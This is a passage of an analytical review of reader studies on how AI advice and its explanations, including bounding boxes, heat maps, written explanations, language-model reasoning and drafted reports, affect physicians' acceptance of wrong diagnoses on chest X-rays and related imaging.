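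Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues found that the gap between right and wrong advice was significantly wider with boxes, at 69 points compared with 59. Three quarters of the extra 10 points come from better answers when the advice was right, so the wider gap is not in itself evidence that boxes make wrong advice more harmful.

Physicians shown boxes did worse than those shown prototypes on four of the eight cases and better on the other four. In case 1, the patient was healthy, but the advice was pneumonia in the lingula, a part of the left lung beside the heart. Of the physicians shown boxes, 6 of 28 answered correctly, compared with 11 of 28 shown prototypes. In case 6, the advice described a broken rib as a lung nodule, and 6 of 27 physicians answered correctly with boxes, compared with 2 of 31 with prototypes.

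The differences amount to four or five answers per case, and chance could easily produce them. Explanations for the individual results are therefore speculative. For example, a box near the heart will usually contain some vague shadow that could pass for pneumonia, whereas a box around a supposed nodule may have drawn a few physicians' attention to the ribs.

Even a precise result would not have fully answered the question, because every physician saw some kind of visual explanation. If prototypes also make wrong advice more convincing, boxes could do harm and still look no worse than prototypes.

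### Why faster agreement need not mean more error

RSNA warns in its announcement of the study that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area. Since accuracy after wrong advice barely differed between the displays, the warning is based mainly on a measure the researchers call "simple trust". They calculate it by dividing the percentage agreement between the final diagnosis and the advice by the seconds the physician spent considering the advice. The score is large and positive for quick agreement, large and negative for quick disagreement, and near zero for a slow decision either way.

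Boxes raised this score by 1.32 overall (p = 0.048 after correction for multiple tests), and by the same amount when the advice was wrong. The researchers call the increased trust in wrong advice the most surprising part of the result.

The measure is flawed because it combines how often physicians agree and how fast they do it. Suppose full agreement counts as 100 and full disagreement as −100. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis after 10 seconds scores 10, and one who accepts it after 20 seconds scores 5, even though they made the same mistake.

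The same thing happens with groups. If 75 of every 100 physicians follow wrong advice and 25 reject it with either display, the average agreement is 50. Dividing 50 by the average times in the table gives a score of about 2.6 with boxes and 2.1 with prototypes, so trust appears to be a fifth higher with boxes even though the error rate is the same.

Physicians were about four seconds quicker with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong. A box is drawn on an X-ray they have already studied, but a prototype adds another patient's X-ray and a caption, and physicians probably spent some of the extra time looking at that second image.

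Spending less time on the wrong advice also did not reliably go with making more errors. On the small pneumothorax at the lung tip, physicians with boxes spent nine seconds less on the wrong advice than those without, and did no worse (21% correct, compared with 18%). On a case of pneumonia, they spent seven seconds more and did slightly worse (48%, compared with 58%). The result for the healthy patient fits the researchers' theory better, since physicians with boxes spent about half as long on the wrong advice and made more errors.

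A more worrying result is that, with either display, physicians spent on average less than a second longer on wrong advice than on right advice. This suggests that most of them did not find the wrong advice puzzling.

### Why only a quarter of the answers were right

Across both displays, physicians diagnosed 107 of 429 cases with wrong advice correctly, or 25%, compared with 44% in 2021. The 2021 scoring counted any rejection of the advice as correct, which probably explains much of the gap. Two other differences between the experiments should have raised the later figure. Radiologists made up 60% of the later participants, compared with 52% of the earlier ones. Gaube and colleagues had also shown the X-ray and advice together, whereas the later participants saw each X-ray before the advice, which should have made them harder to mislead if anchoring depends on seeing the advice first.

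Case 4 offers some support for the scoring explanation. Gaube and colleagues report that physicians in the 2021 experiment did relatively well on it whichever advice they received. In the later experiment, case 4 was a pneumothorax that the wrong advice called pneumonia, and only 15 of 57 physicians diagnosed it correctly. If the case numbers match, many of the 2021 physicians may have seen that pneumonia was wrong without identifying the pneumothorax.

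The scoring doesn't explain the result for the healthy patient as easily. A physician who rejects "pneumonia" for this patient will often answer "normal", which is right under either rule, yet only 17 of 56 did. The scoring probably isn't the whole explanation, though that wrong advice may have been unusually persuasive in 2021 too.

Experience could explain some of the rest, since the later participants had typically practised for fewer years. Both boxes and prototypes may also make wrong advice more convincing than words alone do.

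### The same advice with and without a mark

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested that possibility with heat maps instead of boxes. In the study, 113 American radiologists judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All of them saw a score from 0 to 100 from a working AI model, where a score below 90 meant a suspected lesion. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the regions behind the score. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on five images, missing two of the seven lesions and raising three false alarms.

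| | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy, averaged over patients with and without lesions | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Radiologists with heat maps agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They were still more accurate overall, because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images.

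The radiologists overruled a smaller share of wrong predictions with heat maps than without, although the researchers write in their discussion that explanations made experts more likely to overrule them. The researchers' statement does match a companion experiment, in which factory workers inspecting circuit boards overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heat maps and 86.4% without.

The radiologists' 7-point drop in overruling wrong predictions could be due to chance. If about half of them were in each group and their answers were independent, the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a drop of about 15. Each group found 90.4% of the lesions, so the extra errors probably came from the three false alarms, where the heat map highlighted tissue with no lesion.

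These results modestly support the idea that a mark on the image makes physicians more willing to accept whatever the software reports. They are also another reason not to judge reliance by reading speed, because the radiologists took between 10 and 11 seconds per image with or without the heat map but agreed with the AI more often when they had it.

*Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) tested three displays of a commercial tool's output on ten radiologists, who looked for nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. Eight of the ten preferred the display that combined text, a confidence score and an overlay on the image. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the radiologists scored 0.82 without AI, 0.87 with text alone, 0.77 with text and a confidence score, and 0.80 with all three. Only text alone was a significant improvement on reading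 without AI.

The radiologists had 25 seconds per image, which may have been too short for the fuller displays. Tang and colleagues pooled the tool's right and wrong outputs, so we can't tell from their scores whether the overlay made errors more persuasive. The overlay is also not clearly the cause of the lost benefit, because the display with text and a confidence score did no better.

### Fewer missed cancers on images without a box

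The result most favourable to boxes comes from Bernstein and colleagues, whose five radiologists read the same 90 X-rays with and without them. On the four cancers that the sham AI called normal, the radiologists missed 33.0% without boxes (6 or 7 of 20 readings) and 20.7% with them (about 4 of 20; p = 0.04). On the eight healthy patients it called abnormal, false alarms fell from 86.0% (about 34 of 40 readings) to 80.5% (about 32 of 40), which could be chance (p = 0.19).

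The fall in missed cancers is puzzling, because none of those four images had a box. The researchers drew boxes only where the AI's result was "Abnormal", so for each of the four cancers, radiologists saw the same thing in both sessions, an X-ray with the word "Normal" in the corner.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because boxes reduced the attention radiologists needed for other images. They add that the radiologists may have been less tired.

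The order of the sessions could also explain the result. Every radiologist saw the boxes in the last session, after reading the same X-rays three times. By then they might have remembered a suspicious shadow, or grown more sceptical of software that had twice labelled it normal. Boredom, however, would have made them more likely to accept the wrong advice. The researchers kept the boxes for the end so that a box couldn't reveal the location of a cancer before a later session.

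The false-alarm rate doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because it was 80.5% both with boxes and in the session without boxes where the radiologists believed the AI's results would be deleted. If the explanation based on attention is right, radiologists should need less effort on images with a box, which researchers can test.

### One radiologist who followed the boxes

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found no such saving in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, which recorded the gaze of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers set the boxes' sensitivity and specificity at 80% each and told the radiologists these figures. The radiologists first read all the images with the boxes, then read them again without AI at least two weeks later.

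On the 96 images with a correct box, the radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with the box than without it. But they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image in total and looked over a larger share of the lungs. They seem to have used the box to find the nodule quickly and then checked the rest of the image, rather than simply accepting the advice. Part of the extra time could be because the session with boxes came first, when the radiologists were new to the task.

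The radiologists differed greatly from one another, which the averages do not show. The table shows how many images each of them read correctly, first without AI and then with boxes. The researchers published percentages for most of these groups. The figures for nodules with a box elsewhere were calculated by subtraction from each radiologist's overall sensitivity.

| Type of image | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
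|---|---|---|---|
| No nodule, wrong box (12) | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| Nodule, no box (12) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Nodule, box elsewhere (12) | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| Nodule, correct box (96) | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| No nodule, no box (48) | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |
| All images (180) | 138 → 143 | 133 → 146 | 130 → 147 |

On the 12 images without a nodule, wrong boxes lowered Radiologist 2's correct readings from 7 (58.3%) to 2 (16.7%). The other two radiologists read all 12 correctly unaided, but with the wrong boxes, one misread one image and the other misread two. Radiologist 2 also found 8 of 12 nodules unaided, but none when the box marked the wrong place.

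Radiologist 2 was misled even without a wrong box. Of 12 nodules that the AI left unboxed, Radiologist 2 found 2 with AI and 8 without it. This compares AI with boxes to no AI, so it can't show whether the same advice in words would have misled Radiologist 2 less.

Reading times suggest that Radiologist 2 didn't simply overlook the unmarked nodules. The times come from an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), and the appendix appears to have swapped the labels of the two sessions. With the labels corrected, Radiologist 2 typically spent 4.1 seconds on an image with neither a nodule nor a box, but 11.7 seconds on one with a nodule that the boxes had missed. The radiologist apparently noticed something on those X-rays before deciding against it. That would fit deference, or a reasoned reliance on the stated 80%, better than a failure to look.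 But this interpretation rests on usable recordings for only eight of the 12 images.

Following the boxes also made sense for Radiologist 2, who raised many false alarms when reading alone. With boxes, this radiologist read 13 more images correctly and did about as well as the other two. Copying every box would have given 144 correct readings, about as many as each of the three achieved.

The other two radiologists showed another side effect in the session with boxes. Between them, they called 14 more healthy, unmarked images abnormal, and they found three more of the 12 nodules that had no box. They may have searched unmarked images harder because they knew the AI missed a fifth of nodules. A similar change could have reduced the missed cancers in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, even if the boxes saved no effort. If so, the radiologists in that experiment should also have ordered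 more scans for healthy patients whose images had no box.

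## Whether written explanations mislead more than heat maps

The radiologists tested by Senoner and colleagues overruled slightly fewer of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw heat maps. Newer software often explains its advice in sentences, which may be more persuasive than a heat map. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Kayser and colleagues came close to testing this by showing AI advice with text, a heat map, both or neither.

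### The same images with four displays

The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania. They had training in reading chest X-rays, and some were radiology trainees, but none were specialist radiologists. The researchers screened applicants with a quiz on three X-rays. The online experiment took about an hour, and the best-scoring fifth of participants earned double pay.

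Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each display. The screen showed the image, a few words about the patient and a suggested finding, such as "Pneumonia". The participant then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers rotated the images so that each one appeared equally often with each display. They told participants that each display came from a different AI model, but one model produced all the advice.

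The advice was wrong on 24 of the 80 images (30%). These errors were the model's own, and the researchers selected them from a larger set after three radiologists had checked the advice.

The advice always named a finding, so every wrong suggestion was a false positive, and the experiment can't show whether text makes a wrong "Normal" more convincing. An answer of "maybe present" also seems to have counted as agreement with the AI. On some of the 24 images, one of the three radiologists had probably said "maybe" too, so some of the recorded errors may have been reasonable caution.

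### More agreement with text, right or wrong

When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw only a text explanation were right 6.2 percentage points less often than those who saw only a heat map, and 7.3 points less often than those who saw both. Physicians gave about 510 answers with each display when the advice was wrong, so the gaps amount to about 32 and 37 fewer correct answers.

Over all 80 images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. Text also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, which offset the harm from wrong advice. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average with the other displays.

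A rough calculation shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose text raised agreement with wrong advice by 6 points. It must then have raised agreement with right advice by about 2.4 points to produce the overall rise of 3.5 points. In 100 readings, 70 with right advice and 30 with wrong advice, text would add about 1.7 correct answers and 1.8 errors.

More accurate software would change the balance. If the advice were wrong in only 10 of 100 readings and the two effects stayed the same, text would add about 2.2 correct answers and 0.6 errors. Physicians would be more accurate overall but would still follow more of the wrong advice, and a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice the added errors.

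Written explanations did not make physicians significantly more likely to answer "definitely" instead of "maybe". They seem to have affected whether physicians accepted a finding more than how sure they were of it.

### Accurate explanations for wrong diagnoses

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate every sentence and heat map from 1 to 7 for how much clinically correct information it contained. When the diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists rated how well the explanation picked out image findings that would be relevant to that diagnosis. The researchers then split the explanations at the median into a higher-rated half and a lower-rated half.

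This gives four combinations, each with an example from the paper:

| Advice | Explanation | Name in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less sound | Revealing | The AI suggests atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), and the poor explanations help physicians see the mistake |
| Wrong | Sounder | Misleading | The AI suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), and the highly rated explanations lead physicians to agree |
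| Right | Less sound | Confusing | The AI identifies aspiration (inhaled food or liquid), but physicians do worse than with no explanation |
| Right | Sounder | Convincing | The AI identifies pneumonia, and physicians are very accurate, especially with text |

Wrong advice with a fairly sound explanation misled physicians most when the explanation was written. They were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

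This happens because many lung diseases look alike on an X-ray. Bleeding into the air sacs, infection and fluid from heart failure can all make the lung hazy, so an accurate description of the haziness fits all three.

Suppose 90% of patients with haemorrhage have this haziness, and so do 75% of patients with one of the alternatives. Seeing it multiplies the odds of haemorrhage by only 1.2, so a physician who was 30% sure should now be 34% sure. Someone who treats the accurate description as proof of the diagnosis will be much surer than that. Telling physicians to check the text against the image won't prevent this error, because the text describes the image accurately. They would have to ask which other diseases could produce the same appearance.

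Physicians can still reasonably take a sound explanation as a sign that the advice is right, because explanations of wrong advice in this experiment generally contained much less correct information than explanations of right advice. The misleading cases, in which wrong advice came with a sound explanation, were exceptions.

The 10.1-point figure is less precise than it looks because, if the 24 images with wrong advice divided evenly, only 12 had a sounder explanation. The two sides of the comparison also don't use exactly the same images. Images shown without an explanation had no soundness score, so the researchers classified them by the average score of the explanations other participants saw.

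### What the heat map adds to the text

When sound explanations accompanied correct advice and flawed explanations accompanied wrong advice, physicians were right about 84% of the time with text and a heat map together, 79% with a heat map alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone. (The first three figures are calculated from the published differences.) Text alone therefore gave no benefit even when its quality reliably indicated whether the advice was correct.

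When the soundness of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points (p = 0.06) with heat maps and text together. Text alone showed neither this loss nor the gain seen when they matched. Physicians seem to have responded much less to the quality of the text than to the quality of the heat maps. When the advice was right but the explanation was less sound, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, apparently because flawed text put them off less than a flawed heat map did.

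A heat map may help because readers can easily see when it is badly wrong. If the software suggests pneumonia but the heat map highlights the shoulder, even an inexperienced reader has reason to doubt the suggestion. This fits the finding that physicians who correctly rejected the AI's advice rated less sound heat maps as more useful. Showing a heat map beside a written explanation might also expose conflicts between the two, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

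Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, which increases the chance that some look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, some effects were no longer significant. They report that the benefit of showing both explanations when their soundness matched that of the advice remained significant. The evidence against text alone is weaker. If every answer is independent, the standard error of the 6.2-point gap is about 3 points, so the gap is only borderline significant even before correction.

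### Preferring the display that misleads

After the experiment, participants ranked the four supposed models. The one with text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by those with both text and heat maps (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps alone (3.11). Participants estimated that the heat-map model was 17% less accurate than the text model, although the two were equally accurate by design.

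If a hospital chose its software by asking physicians which version they trusted, it would therefore probably choose text alone, even though physicians rejected the fewest wrong suggestions with that display. However, physicians did rate explanations as more useful on images where they answered correctly than where they answered wrongly, and this was about equally true for every type of explanation.

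Physicians accepted more wrong advice with text explanations than with heat maps, even though they spent longer on each image. They took an average of 36.0 seconds per image with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent no more time on images with unsound explanations, so they either didn't notice the problems or resolved them quickly.

These results support the idea that written explanations encourage physicians to accept advice without checking it, provided "without checking" doesn't just mean "quickly". Anchoring explains the misleading cases at least as well, because a written explanation gives the physician a list of features to confirm.

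### Heat maps of a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment was a demanding test of whether hospital clinicians can recognize bad advice from a bad heat map. Some of the models were biased, and according to Malcom and Smith, their heat maps showed this by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations should have been revealing, in Kayser and colleagues' terms.

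The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heat maps. The table shows how accuracy changed from the unaided baseline of 73.0%.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

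Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, but this recovery could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2 points, almost two thirds of the original loss. The experiment rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one, so it doesn't contradict the finding that poor heat maps can help.

Sarah Jabbour offers a reason for the small effect. Malcom and Smith quote her as saying "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A clinician who sees colour over the ribs may not realise that the model based its diagnosis of pneumonia on bone. They may assume that heat maps are always a little inaccurate, and read the prediction anyway.

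These findings on heat maps may not apply to boxes, because heat maps differ from boxes and can highlight tissue unrelated to the reported disease. No chest X-ray experiment appears to have compared boxes with written explanations alone when the advice was wrong. Bernstein and colleagues added boxes to a single word, "Abnormal", and Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared boxes with prototype images.

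### Longer reasoning from language models

Kayser and colleagues' software wrote only brief explanations. Current language models can write several paragraphs of reasoning, which could either persuade readers more or give them more chances to find a mistake.

The experiment by Song and colleagues on mixed chest imaging, which AuntMinnie describes, suggests that higher-quality reasoning makes AI suggestions more persuasive. Such reasoning was associated with 1.71 times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, which would raise a 50% acceptance rate to 63%. Readers were also less likely to reject a correct suggestion when the reasoning was better (odds ratio 0.79). In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumour, an uncommon, benign-sounding tumour of the lung lining. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted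 it.

Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). But the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad reasoning to the same cases. A language model may write its most convincing wrong explanations for cases that resemble another disease, and readers might have misdiagnosed many of those cases without the model.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to different kinds of text from GPT-4 or to no AI. The 20 cases were CT and MRI scans. One group saw a short answer, another saw the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

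Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, and radiologists who saw it followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. With the short answer, they followed 25.0% of wrong diagnoses when the explanation was correct and 30.6% when it was incorrect. With the list of five, those figures were 63.3% and 80.0%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes radiologists less likely to consider anything outside it.

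In these figures, correct explanations were associated with less agreement with a wrong diagnosis, the reverse of what Kayser and colleagues found. Neither comparison of wrong diagnoses is strong evidence, though. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the short answer and seven with the list. These were not all the same cases, so the list may have contained wrong diagnoses that radiologists would have chosen anyway. The short answer also averaged 63 words, so the comparison was mostly between different kinds of text, not between text and no text.

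Readers' experience might explain part of the difference from Kayser and colleagues' result. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, while many of the participants who over-relied on text were students or junior doctors. Students may be unable to check each step of an argument, as an experienced radiologist can, and so may judge it only by whether it sounds right.

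Written explanations can also tell readers what to check in the image instead of giving reasons for a conclusion. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung.

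When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times without it. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. They rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2%, a difference of about nine answers out of 168 in each group. Han and colleagues don't treat the higher rejection rate as evidence of better diagnosis, and the evidence that participants looked more is stronger than the evidence that looking more helped them.

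### Errors in drafted reports

The words of an AI-drafted report, unlike those of an explanation, become the physician's own unless the physician changes them. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) compares editing a draft to a senior radiologist checking a trainee's report.

AI-written chest X-ray reports often need correction. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) found at least one clinically significant error in 19.9% of the reports from an early system. It also found errors in 8.1% of radiologists' original reports on abnormal X-rays in one dataset. A newer system reached 88.4% acceptability in a study described in ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), but its reports were usable without revision less often than radiologists' reports were.

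The most relevant experiment with planted errors used chest CT scans, not X-rays. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 prepare drafts for 20 scans and put one to three errors into half of them. Three readers edited these drafts or a standard template that described a normal scan. Drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report when readers started from a draft and 0.38 when they started from the template. This difference could be due to chance.

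Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors survived, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum share that readers corrected. About 15 of the 30 drafts had planted errors, between 15 and 45 in total, and the 30 finished reports contained about eight significant errors. Even if all eight were planted, the readers must have corrected about half or more of the planted errors. This assumes that the planted errors were clinically significant, since smaller ones could have survived without being counted.

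The display also made false positives easier to catch than missed findings, because it highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, real or not. A missed finding left only an ordinary sentence about normal anatomy. The comparison was also lenient on omissions, because a reader who forgot to edit the normal template would make the same kind of mistake. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

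Reader studies of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports measure speed and quality, but none found for this question counts how many of the drafts' errors reached the signed report. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for several findings. That study's corresponding author worked for the developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists' reports scored 4.36 for quality with drafts and 4.12 without them. These averages don't show how readers performed on images where the draft was wrong.

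In an experiment with five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, the share of AI-generated drafts that the radiologists approved without revision rose considerably over time, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers interpret this as growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned which drafts deserved trust, or they may have checked less carefully, and distinguishing the two would require counting the errors they approved.

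Asking radiologists whether the AI misled them can't replace counting how often it did. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, gave two radiologists full AI reasoning and a ready-made report for ten X-rays. Both generally agreed that the AI "did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions". Their agreement is only an opinion, because they would have corrected any mistake they knew the AI had caused. They had also read each X-ray without AI shortly before, which left the reasoning little chance to mislead them and probably accounts for some of the time they saved.

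The wider literature has the same gap. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies, 36 of them on chest X-rays, and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The studies reported significant errors, omissions and invented findings too inconsistently for the reviewers to combine the results.

Even a study designed to count surviving errors would have to define an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each set of reports and disagreed about which errors it contained. Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by planting the errors, because they would know in advance which sentences were false.

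## Whether the errors of working AI systems mislead readers as planted ones do

When researchers plant errors, they know in advance which advice is false, but the conditions are artificial and may exaggerate the harm. The researchers chose errors that sounded plausible, and mistakes could not harm patients. Many of the readers were trainees who answered online, and between 13% and 30% of the advice was wrong. But the experiments also leave out conditions that make checking harder in hospitals. A physician with a queue of X-rays has less time for each one, and may stop checking software that is nearly always right.

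### Which way the artificial conditions push

Planting only plausible errors probably exaggerates the harm of each error, because working software also makes absurd errors that physicians can easily reject. But working software tends to err on difficult images, where physicians are least sure of their own reading. It is unknown which effect is larger. Using trainees as readers probably also exaggerates the harm, if experience protects readers of chest X-rays as it seems to protect readers of mammograms.

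The absence of a real patient may matter less than one would expect. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital, and found no discernible difference in accuracy between them and the radiologists who had read the same X-rays while the patients were in care. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the results. The participants therefore seem to have tried about as hard as radiologists do at work. They might still contradict an AI more freely when a mistake can't harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit.

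Time pressure probably makes wrong advice more harmful in hospitals than in experiments, but the size of this effect is unknown because the planted-error experiments didn't compare readers who had the same advice but different amounts of time.

The share of advice that is wrong could make a working system's errors more or less misleading than planted ones, depending on the kind of error. The table compares the errors that Bernstein and colleagues planted with those expected from software of typical accuracy among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer.

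| | "Normal" results that are wrong | "Abnormal" results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 4 of 41 (10%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| 1,000 patients, 20 with cancer | About 3 of 875 (0.3%) | About 108 of 125 (86%) |

A physician who used such software for a year could learn that most of its alarms are false and that "Normal" is almost always right. The experiments may exaggerate how often false alarms mislead physicians and understate how often a wrong "Normal" does. The difference in reliability between alarms and "Normal" results is smaller in an emergency department, where more patients are ill. Commercial tools seem to err towards false alarms. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) reports that four of them missed about as many findings as radiologists did on 2,040 X-rays, but produced more false alarms.

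Readers may check less even when errors are common. In the mammography study that found a 32-point drop in sensitivity, radiologists looked less at images where the AI had missed a cancer, AuntMinnie reports. Yet *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases had false negatives and 14 had false positives. If radiologists search less carefully with software that errs this often, they might take even less care when errors are rare.

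### How radiologists combine a working model's output with their own reading

Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the actual output of CheXpert, with no planted errors. CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, gave a probability for each finding on a list. The radiologists studied 50 examples of its output before starting. For each patient, they estimated the probability of each finding and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

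The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, focuses on two broad findings: airspace opacity (white areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs. On these, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when the AI gave the finding an intermediate probability.

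Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two departures from Bayes' rule. First, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. On the logarithmic scale, where the correct weight is 1, they gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. With these weights, the reader in the earlier example, who was 80% sure of cancer before seeing the AI's "normal" result, would end up about 67% sure instead of the 37% that Bayes' rule gives.

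The second departure is correlation neglect. Besides making radiologists count shared evidence twice, it can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity, and the AI gives this patient a probability of 30%. Someone who hasn't seen the image should now think an opacity more likely. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow, and the AI usually gives such shadows 70%, the 30% should make them less confident that it is an opacity. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own becomes more confident instead.

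The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap led radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those the AI moved their estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the reference standard. In another 25.1%, radiologists moved in the right direction without going too far, and their estimates improved by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, they moved in the right direction but could overshoot, and their estimates worsened by 3.2 points. These effects almost cancel out, so the average gain was close to zero.

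These radiologists' reluctance to follow the AI seems to conflict with the planted-error experiments, in which wrong advice reversed many correct answers, but even a small change in probability can reverse a decision. The radiologists' choices implied that a false positive was about half as bad as a false negative, so they should have recommended follow-up at any probability above about 33%. If software of typical accuracy returned "normal", a radiologist who gave it full weight would decide against follow-up whenever their initial probability was between 33% and 77%. With the weights estimated for these radiologists, that range narrows to between 33% and about 45%.

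By this calculation, a wrong "normal" should mislead only radiologists who were already unsure, and less often than if they relied fully on the AI. The difference from the planted-error results may have little to do with whether the errors were real. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists heard a one-word verdict, while those in this experiment saw a list of percentages, which may be easier to discount.

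Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, which suggests that they do not follow AI mainly to protect themselves legally. That motive would lead them to raise their estimates when the AI gave a higher probability, but seldom to lower them.

### Large errors and moderate ones

Yu and colleagues analysed data from 140 radiologists in the same experiment, so their study isn't independent evidence. They covered 15 findings and measured error as the distance between an estimate and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how the AI changed radiologists' estimates, by the size of the AI's own error.

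| Error in the AI's prediction | Average change in radiologists' error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points larger (95% interval 9.4 to 24.3) |

Errors made by a working system therefore mislead radiologists, and larger errors mislead them more. An average shift of 16.8 points could mean that every radiologist moved a little toward the AI's answer or that a few adopted it completely.

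The worst errors were rare, with 371 judgements in the last row compared with 176,130 in the first. By a rough calculation, they offset only about a twentieth of the gain from the accurate predictions. Since the AI's overall effect was close to zero, most of the loss must have come from errors of 20 to 80 points. Planted-error experiments test advice that is completely wrong, so they miss much of the harm that a system giving probabilities can do.

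The direction of the error also mattered. Every prediction in the last row was too high, so the most harmful errors were false alarms. When the AI's prediction was 20 to 60 points too low, radiologists' estimates improved by 2 to 3 points. This can happen when the radiologist's first estimate is even lower. If the reference probability is 70% and a radiologist starts at 10%, an AI prediction of 30% is 40 points too low but still moves the radiologist closer to the reference, which a planted "Normal" can't do.

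The pattern reversed for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and bacterial pneumonia, where more accurate predictions went with worse effects. Yu and colleagues warn that the AI's accuracy varied with the patient, so the difficulty of the X-ray could explain part of the pattern. They suggest that future researchers set the predictions artificially, which would mean planting errors.

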